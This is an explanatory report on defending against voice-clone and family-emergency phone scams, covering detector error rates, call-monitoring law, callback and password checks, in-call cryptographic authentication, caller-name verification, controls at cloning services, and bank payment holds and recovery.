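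Podonos has released versions of its test that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but hadn't published results for them by its October list. Until it does, buyers can't tell whether the products that do best on clean recordings also do best on calls.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95% of clones with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million calls, 100 would use a clone and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 calls, producing 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

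*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of calls that use a clone, *d* the share of clones the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate:

share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

For half the alerts to be right, there must be as many true alerts as false ones. That requires *p* × *d* = (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

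*f* = (0.0001 × 0.95) / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000095, or 0.0095%

The detector could then raise no more than one false alarm in about 10,500 genuine calls. The table shows results for other hypothetical figures, assuming a million calls and a 95% detection rate for clones throughout.

| Calls that use a clone | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
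| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The two leading systems on the Podonos list had a false positive rate of about 0.1%. For half the alerts to be right, the rate would have to be roughly a tenth of that, or 0.0095%. The test contains only 2,262 real clips, too few to show that a product had reached that level. To be 95% confident of having reached it, a developer would have to test about 32,000 genuine calls without a false alarm.

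False alarms become more likely when software checks a live call repeatedly. A five-minute call checked every 15 seconds is checked 20 times. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, about 18% of genuine calls would set off an alarm. In practice the errors would tend to affect the same voices and connections, so the share would be lower, but a false positive rate measured on single clips can still understate the rate for whole calls.

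As the last row of the table suggests, a detector is far more useful when something else has already made a call suspicious, such as an unknown number or a request for money. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend concentrating checks on high-stakes decisions. They point out that people might accept many false alarms if each one only led to a call back before a large transfer, but would not tolerate the same number if each one cut off a routine call.

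### A synthetic voice can be honest

Many lawful callers use synthetic voices. Businesses use AI agents to confirm appointments and take orders, and some call centres use software that changes a worker's accent as they speak. People who have lost their speech to illness may talk through a device, sometimes in a copy of their own voice made from old recordings. If such a person called their grandmother, a detector could correctly identify the voice as synthetic but wrongly warn her of a scam.

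Suppose that one call in 1,000 used a lawful synthetic voice and one in 10,000 used a cloned voice for fraud. Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag 1,100 calls in a million, and only 100 of them, or 9%, would be scams. That share will probably fall as businesses put more AI agents on the phone.

The boundary between real and synthetic speech is also becoming less clear. Neural codecs, a newer kind of compression, rebuild speech with methods much like those of cloning software. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) reports that two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had equal error rates of 8% to 9% on that test but 39% to 43% on speech involving these codecs. Retraining helped, but the detectors learned to recognise traces of the codecs themselves. If phone companies adopted the same codecs, such a detector might flag real voices that had only been compressed.

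A voice-clone detector also can't identify scammers who use their own voices. The Boston callers apparently did, so even a perfect detector would have correctly reported a human speaker, which a victim might take as a sign that the call was safe. An app that flags only cloned voices would at least avoid this false reassurance.

### Who may analyse a call?

The US federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the content of a call but allows it if one person on the call consents, so federal law lets people turn on a scam detector for their own calls. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record or listen in on a private call, and California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

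Carriers have less legal freedom to monitor calls than their customers do. The Wiretap Act lets a carrier intercept calls when necessary to provide its service or protect its property, but forbids random monitoring except for quality checks. A carrier that screened the audio of every call without permission would take a serious legal risk. Call analytics avoid most of this risk because they use calling patterns instead of speech.

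Lawsuits in California show how the risk could extend to software companies. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to the customer service lines of Verizon and other companies sued Google, whose AI had processed the calls to assist the staff. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could be an outside listener if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. That August, another judge let a similar suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI agents take restaurant orders by phone.

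Neither decision was a final ruling that the company had broken the law, and neither case involved a scam detector on someone's own phone. But the reasoning gives developers a strong incentive to process calls on the phone and keep no copy, since a company that never receives the audio can't use it. Developers need realistic calls to improve their detectors, but collecting them from customers weakens that defence.

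European Union law is stricter as written. The ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than a call's users from listening to or otherwise intercepting it without the consent of "the users concerned", which seems to include both speakers. They can make exceptions to prevent crime. The General Data Protection Regulation adds limits, especially on voiceprints that identify a person.

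*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a paper by the detector company Resemble AI, concludes that the company's product can monitor calls lawfully under these rules without processing the meaning of conversations. In tests on 10,240 samples, the detector's accuracy didn't depend on what the speaker said, or on the speaker's age, sex or region. This is useful evidence that the detector isn't biased, but the legal conclusion doesn't follow from it. The directive restricts interception of the call itself, and a detector has to process the call's audio even if it ignores the words.

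Running the software on the recipient's phone is the best answer to these objections so far. Detectors can be small and still accurate. One of Delgado's had only 3.6 million adjustable values, about a hundredth the size of the others, and caught 89.4% of fakes in the easier call conditions. Some legal doubt remains because the caller still hasn't agreed to the analysis, and running it on the phone doesn't reduce false alarms.

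### Getting a warning to the victim in time

Phone makers control access to call audio. Apple doesn't give other companies' apps access to ordinary calls on the iPhone, and Google has blocked most Android apps from capturing both sides of a call since 2019. In 2022 Google also banned apps in its store from using features meant for disabled users to get around the block. These restrictions protect people from spyware, but they may also leave an independent developer with no way to run an excellent detector during a call. Apple, Google, Samsung and carriers with their own calling apps are in a much better position to run one.

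Carriers also cannot analyse the sound of WhatsApp and Signal calls, because the apps encrypt it between the two phones. The maker of the app or the phone could still build in a detector, since the sound is not encrypted on the phone itself.

How quickly a detector has to work depends on the scam. *SENTRY* (2026) argues for a verdict within the first seconds of a call, because the money may be gone by the time anyone analyses a recording. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring the time between the warning and when the victim could act on the scammer's request. If the scammer wants a security code, the victim could act within a minute. The Boston victims had to get cash and wait for a driver, so even a warning minutes after the call could have saved their money if they had believed it.

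Frequent false alarms would make a warning harder to believe. With the same 1% false positive rate and one clone in 10,000 calls, someone who answers five calls a day would get about 18 false warnings a year and a real cloned call about once every five and a half years. By then they would have reasonably learned to ignore the warnings. Ho and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a system prevents the harmful action, using a comparison group that has no protection.

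### Genuine calls flagged or blocked as scams

Some detectors make far more mistakes on genuine speech than their overall accuracy suggests. On the October Podonos list, Reality Defender's product flagged as fake 53.7% of the real clips it accepted for analysis, but missed 3.6% of the fakes. Hive's product flagged 2.4% of real clips but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, which reports the first results, advises buyers to choose a detector based on which error would harm them more.

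Phone compression alone can make a detector mistake genuine speech for a fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* reports that, despite poor results on ASVspoof 5, one of its detectors caught almost every fake. The errors came from genuine speech that had been compressed, sometimes very heavily. On a phone network, such errors could repeatedly affect the same people, such as those with a weak signal or an old handset.

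There is less public evidence about calls that carriers wrongly block or label because of the number's calling pattern. Carriers rarely publish how many genuine calls they stop. A clinic that rings hundreds of patients in a morning can look like a robocaller, and a patient who sees "Scam Likely" on the screen may miss the call and never learn who made it.

In the United States, carriers must provide a free way to dispute a blocking decision, and in 2025 the FCC chose a standard code for telling callers on internet-based networks that analytics software has blocked their call. A call that is labelled but not blocked doesn't trigger that code. The phone still rings, so a business with a wrongly labelled number may notice only that fewer people are answering.

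## What can stop a scam when the number is genuine and the voice sounds right?

A victim can expose even a perfect clone of a relative's voice by ringing the relative's usual number or asking for a password the scammer doesn't know. But a frightened person may do neither, so the last defence is often a bank that delays the payment. Software that proves a caller's identity during the call has worked in simulations, but both people must have installed it beforehand.

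A scammer can call from a genuine number in two ways. Usually the scammer would rent or own the number and, posing as the victim's grandson, say he had borrowed a phone. In the harder case, the scammer has had the grandson's own number moved to a new SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints of such SIM swaps in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, with losses of about $17 million. Some of those thieves probably wanted the security codes that banks send by text, so SIM swaps for family-emergency calls are presumably even rarer.

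| Check | What a successful check proves | If the scammer has taken over the relative's number |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing the relative's usual number | The person who answers has that number | Fails, because the scammer answers |
| Family password | The caller knows the password | Still works |
| Authentication carried in the call's audio | The calling device holds a secret key | Still works, unless the scammer also has the phone or its key |
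| Verified name on the screen | A carrier has checked the name attached to the line | Fails, because the relative's line is verified |

### Ringing back and asking for a password

If the grandmother rings her grandson on his usual number and he answers, safe at home, the scam fails, however good the clone was. If he doesn't answer, she still can't tell whether the story is true, because being in a police cell would explain his silence. She then needs to ring someone else, such as his parents.

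Scammers try to stop victims from checking the story by demanding secrecy and keeping them on the line. The fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter lasted five hours. A second person in the house can ring the daughter while the call continues, but someone who lives alone has to hang up on what sounds like a child in danger to make that check.

A family password avoids that choice because the victim can ask for it without hanging up. In a December 2024 warning about AI fraud, the FBI recommended agreeing on a secret word or phrase. The password should not be a pet's name or anything else that appears on social media. Relatives also have to keep it from callers who ask for it first, since a scammer with a clone of the grandmother's voice could call the grandson and get it from him.

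People forget passwords, especially ones they never use. A grandson who really had been in an accident might not remember his, so a grandparent who hears a wrong answer should call another relative rather than refuse to help. Passwords also work poorly for someone with dementia, and few people will agree on one with every friend or colleague who might ask for money.

Asking a caller about something recent and private can expose a scam, and it needs no preparation. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. He was calm enough to think of a good question, and the scammer couldn't have found the answer online. The name of a grandson's school would be a much weaker test, because a scammer might find it online.

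Another option is to test the voice by asking the caller to whisper, sing or laugh. Cloning software trained mostly on ordinary speech may do these badly. But a caller who claims to be injured or in custody has an easy excuse to refuse. Unlike a password, the test can also become less reliable if developers train later versions of the software on whispering and singing.

### Payment rules at work

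A company can make the check compulsory, which a family can't easily do. Under a second-channel rule, an employee must confirm any request for a payment or a change of bank details through a contact method already on file. Many companies also require two people to approve large transfers. The Arup employee had seen and heard several apparent colleagues, but they were all in the same fake video meeting. Calling one of the real colleagues on a number from the company directory would have been a separate check.

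The rule has to cover the chief executive, because a scammer will choose the voice that staff are least willing to question. Otherwise an employee has to decide whether an urgent request from the boss justifies an exception, which is what the scammer wants. Small firms are harder to protect because the owner may be the only person who can confirm a payment, and may really be unreachable, for example on a plane.

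Two of the FBI's cases from 2025 show why the contact details must come from somewhere other than the request. An elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email, supposedly from the title company handling the purchase, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. In the other case, a group of buyers sent over $449,000 after receiving an email supposedly from their lawyers. Ringing a number given in either email could have reached the scammer. Neither case involved a cloned voice, but the same precaution applies when a manager rings and offers a "new mobile number" for confirmation.

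### Do warnings and training help?

Warnings can have a large effect in an experiment. In the test of the ViKing calling system, the strongest warning cut the share of people who disclosed information by 44 percentage points, though a third of those who received it still disclosed it. The participants had also agreed to take part in research. A warning half-remembered from a leaflet two years ago would probably do much less for someone who thinks their grandson is crying on the phone.

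Training people to recognise artificial voices looks less promising, since practice improved listeners' accuracy only slightly in one experiment and not at all in another. Teaching people to ring back no matter how the voice sounds makes more sense, because they don't have to notice anything wrong.

The FBI's slogan is "Take a Beat", which HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* explains as resisting pressure to act quickly and assessing the situation before handing over money. The advice is sound, but the people who most need it may not know that it applies to them. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed.

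The FBI estimates that these contacts saved the victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. The total depends on guesses about how much more the victims would have sent, but individual cases are persuasive. Agents stopped one person from selling a house to invest $500,000 and another from cashing out $750,000 in retirement savings. But investment frauds go on for weeks or months, which gives an investigator time to find the victim. A family-emergency scam may be over in an afternoon, so the warning has to come from a source already at hand, such as a relative, a bank clerk or the phone itself.

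### Authentication hidden in the sound of a call

Two phones can check each other without relying on either person's memory. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, describe software that hides the check in the sound of the conversation, so it needs no internet connection and no cooperation from the carriers. The grandson and grandmother first install the software and share a secret key, ideally in person. When he rings her, the phones take four steps:

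1. His phone adds a faint signal to his speech to announce that it wants to prove his identity.
2. Her phone hides a challenge in her speech, made up of a random number and a number identifying the call.
3. His phone combines the challenge with the secret key to calculate a response, and hides that in his speech.
4. Her phone makes the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a signal to confirm.

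The response has this form:

response = first 128 bits of HMAC(*K*, *N* followed by *S*)

*K* is the shared key, *N* is the random number and *S* is the number identifying the call. HMAC is a standard calculation whose result nobody can practically predict without the key. A scammer can't reuse a recording of an earlier call because the next call has a different challenge. A perfect copy of the grandson's voice doesn't help either, because the voice isn't part of the calculation.

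The check is slow because software can hide very little data in the sound of a phone call. It adds one bit, a 0 or a 1, to every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. The challenge and the response are 128 bits each, but the software expands each to 511 bits so that the receiving phone can repair up to 55 errors. Sending both takes about 41 seconds. With the other signals and any repeats, the whole process averaged 63 seconds.

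The repairs are essential because, even with clean audio and the default signal strength, about 8% of bits arrived wrong, or about 41 errors on average in a 511-bit message. The check succeeded on the first attempt in 86% of these calls. When the researchers filtered out high and low frequencies in a fifth of each message, the expected number of errors rose to about 52, close to the limit, and first-attempt success fell to 62%. Repeating the failed parts up to twice with a stronger signal raised success to 95% with the filter and 99.2% with clean audio.

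An attacker without the key never passed, as the mathematics predicts. It is less certain how well the method would work on real phones. Rabhi and colleagues tested it on recorded phone conversations sent through a simulated connection, using a computer limited to roughly the power of a phone. They added noise, echo, filtering, delays and volume changes, but their list of distortions doesn't include the speech compression that mobile networks use. Many of the failures came during silence or long, low-pitched vowels, which hide the signal poorly. A grandmother who listened quietly might give her phone too little speech to carry the challenge.

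An ordinary app would also have trouble accessing call audio, because Apple and Google restrict it. The phone makers could build the method in, but they could then perhaps send the same check over the internet much faster. The audio version would still be useful for landlines and for calls made without a data connection.

CallShield can't authenticate first-time callers because they have no shared key. It also can't protect someone who believes a caller's claim to be using a borrowed phone. If the caller doesn't start the check, the software treats the call as unauthenticated, as it would nearly every other call the grandmother receives. The missing confirmation helps only if she knows that her grandson's calls always have one and won't accept an excuse. A bank could use the system more consistently by giving every customer a key when they open an account and telling them never to trust a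 call without the confirmation.

### A verified name on the screen

People answering a call can use a displayed name without preparing in advance. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring any carrier that shows a customer an A-level attestation, for example as a green tick, to also send the caller's verified name (Federal Register, 2025). Carriers could avoid this duty by not showing the attestation. Originating carriers that send names would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify them, and the FCC asked what those measures should be.

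Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN, is one way to send the caller's name. It puts the name in a signed token, along with optional details such as a company logo or the reason for the call. As with the number, the signature would reveal a change made along the route, but it can't show that the carrier checked the name properly.

The evidence the FCC cites is mostly about whether people answer. In one survey, 73% said they would pick up if they saw the caller's name, 76% if they also saw a logo, and 78% if they saw the reason for the call as well. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, says customers are up to 105% more likely to answer a call that displays a brand. These figures matter to a clinic whose patients ignore its calls, but they don't show that displaying names prevents fraud. A scammer who got a name verified would also benefit from the extra trust.

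Verified caller names should help most when a scammer claims to be from a well-known bank, because an honest carrier wouldn't verify the bank's name for anyone else. They do little against a scammer who clones a grandson's voice. If the caller says he has borrowed a phone, a stranger's verified name on the screen is consistent with that story. A second caller posing as the grandson's lawyer could use a line belonging to a legally registered front company with "Legal Services" in its name.

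Some honest callers would have no name to show, or the wrong one. The Federal Register text includes questions about family plans, where the caller often isn't the person who pays the bill, and about children, people who use a nickname, and domestic violence shelters that need to stay anonymous. Other questions cover which landlines and assistive devices can display a name.

TransNexus' *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name* advises terminating carriers to remove both the name and the tick when the signing carrier has a bad reputation. That is sensible, but the customer's safety would then depend on the carrier's analytics as well as the name check.

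That article's title is misleading, because the FCC adopted only a request for comments. The comment period ended on February 3, 2026, and Readymode's *New FCC Compliance Changes To Keep An Eye On in 2026* (2026) reported that the FCC had not yet addressed the comments. On October 1, 2026, the FCC released an order adopting other proposals from the same set, on consent to robocalls and on fraud alerts from banks. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) lists no rule on caller names among the changes.

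### Controls at the cloning service

A cloning company could stop some scams before the call by refusing to copy a voice without the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies it tested required little more than a ticked box. For a stronger check, a company could ask the speaker to read out a random sentence, then compare that recording with the sample. This can still fail, since a scammer could try to produce the sentence with another company's clone.

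Companies could also refuse to clone voices on a list of politicians and celebrities. This might have stopped the fake Biden message, but it would not stop scammers from cloning the voice of a victim's grandchild, because no company has a list that covers private individuals.

After the crime, a voice-cloning company's customer records can help investigators link a recording to a payment card, an internet address and the voice sample the customer uploaded, much as an originating carrier's records can identify a caller. Investigators first need to know which company made the clone. They could find out from a watermark, a faint signal that the company adds to all the speech it generates and can later detect with its own software.

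Watermarks are hard to detect in phone calls. Rabhi and colleagues compared four systems and found that they work at sampling rates of 12,000 to 44,100 measurements a second, while a traditional phone line uses 8,000. The four also need about a second of audio or more at a time. An investigator with a recording can work with that, but it rules them out for CallShield's purpose. CallShield's watermark was designed for phone audio, yet at the default strength, the software recovered no complete 16-bit message when white noise covered 80% of the clip. A cloning company could make its watermark more robust by repeating a few bits throughout a recording.

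A scammer also has a reason to remove a cloning company's watermark, but would gain nothing by damaging CallShield's hidden signal, because that makes the check fail. The CallShield researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to damage the signal. To remove a watermark, a scammer could try adding noise or running the speech through other software until the mark disappeared.

Openly available models make all of these controls less effective. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account, faces no consent check and can delete the code that adds a watermark, so the absence of a watermark would not be evidence that a voice was real. The clone would also be nearly as realistic as a commercial one. The controls could still stop careless or impulsive offenders and help police to catch them.

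### Slowing the payment

A bank can interrupt the scam without knowing anything about the call. Since October 2024, British payment companies have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously, they had to complete it by the end of the next business day. Singapore's main banks introduced a more automatic rule in October 2025. If online transfers within a day would take more than half the money from an account holding at least S$50,000, the bank rejects the transfer or holds it for 24 hours.

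A delay helps only if the victim learns the truth before it ends. That seems likely in a family-emergency scam, because the real grandson will probably ring or answer his phone within a day. It is less likely in an investment scam, where the victim may trust the fraudster for months. Singapore has therefore let its police go further since July 2025. They can order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed, initially for up to 30 days. This takes away a competent adult's control of their money, so it is hard to justify except as a last resort.

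Finland provides some evidence that banks can stop a large share of losses to phone scams. Its banks blocked or recovered 62% of the money involved in "safe account" scams in 2025. Because that figure includes money recovered later, it doesn't show how much delaying payments helped. SK Telecom's small test with a South Korean bank also suggests that information about the call helps a bank decide which payments to hold.

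Confirmation of payee is a quicker check. The bank compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. Britain's largest banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It should catch a scammer who says an account belongs to the local court when it belongs to a private individual. But the names will match if the scammer gives the account holder's real name and calls him a lawyer's assistant.

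A bank that holds a payment usually needs to contact the customer. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft of the order it released in October, explains that American banks could send automated fraud alerts without prior consent only to mobile numbers that customers had given them. The order relaxed this exemption from November 25, 2026, to make it easier for banks to alert customers. Scammers imitate these alerts, so banks' alerts should tell customers to ring the number on their bank card instead of asking for a code or a transfer.

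None of this applies once the victim has the money in cash or gold. In 2025 the FBI recorded about 725 complaints of scams in which couriers collected gold, with losses of $312 million, or around $430,000 each. The Boston callers also had drivers collect cash. The bank can intervene only when the customer withdraws the money or pays the gold dealer. Britain's Banking Protocol lets branch staff call the police to the branch if they suspect that a customer is being scammed. Staff may have to persuade a customer whom the scammer has told to lie about what the money is for.

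### Getting the money back

Banks can sometimes stop a transfer after the victim has sent the money. The victim asks their bank to recall it and reports the fraud to the FBI, whose recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team tries to follow it there. In 2025 the team made 3,900 attempts to freeze stolen money, involving $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58%.

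That percentage doesn't show what a typical scam victim can expect. There were only 3,900 attempts to freeze money that year, against more than a million complaints to the FBI, and the average attempt involved almost $300,000. In earlier years most attempts concerned business email compromise, though cases of tech support fraud and hijacked bank accounts increased in 2025. The attempts mostly involved transfers between banks, which can be traced and frozen, and victims had reported them with enough detail to act on. The money frozen was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI, and freezing an account doesn't guarantee that the victim gets everything back.

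Older victims did a little worse. The team tried 642 times to freeze money lost by people aged 60 and over, and froze $32.9 million of $65.4 million, or 50%. Tech support scams and hijacked accounts made up 360 of those cases, business email and property fraud 104, and investment fraud 64. The other 114 covered all other kinds of fraud, so family emergency scams can have been only a small part of the total. People aged 60 and over reported total losses of $7.7 billion, more than 100 times the amount in these cases.

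Acting quickly and reaching the right contact can greatly improve the chance of recovering money already sent. The home buyers who had sent $449,000 reported the fraud to their bank, but their lawyers couldn't reach the receiving bank. After the FBI's recovery team contacted the receiving bank, the bank confirmed that it still had the full amount on hold.

A recall can also protect the next victim. When the Missouri buyer reported the $1.3 million transfer in March 2025, the team had the receiving account frozen. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and was following instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to check the instructions for the transfer. They were fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the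 money.
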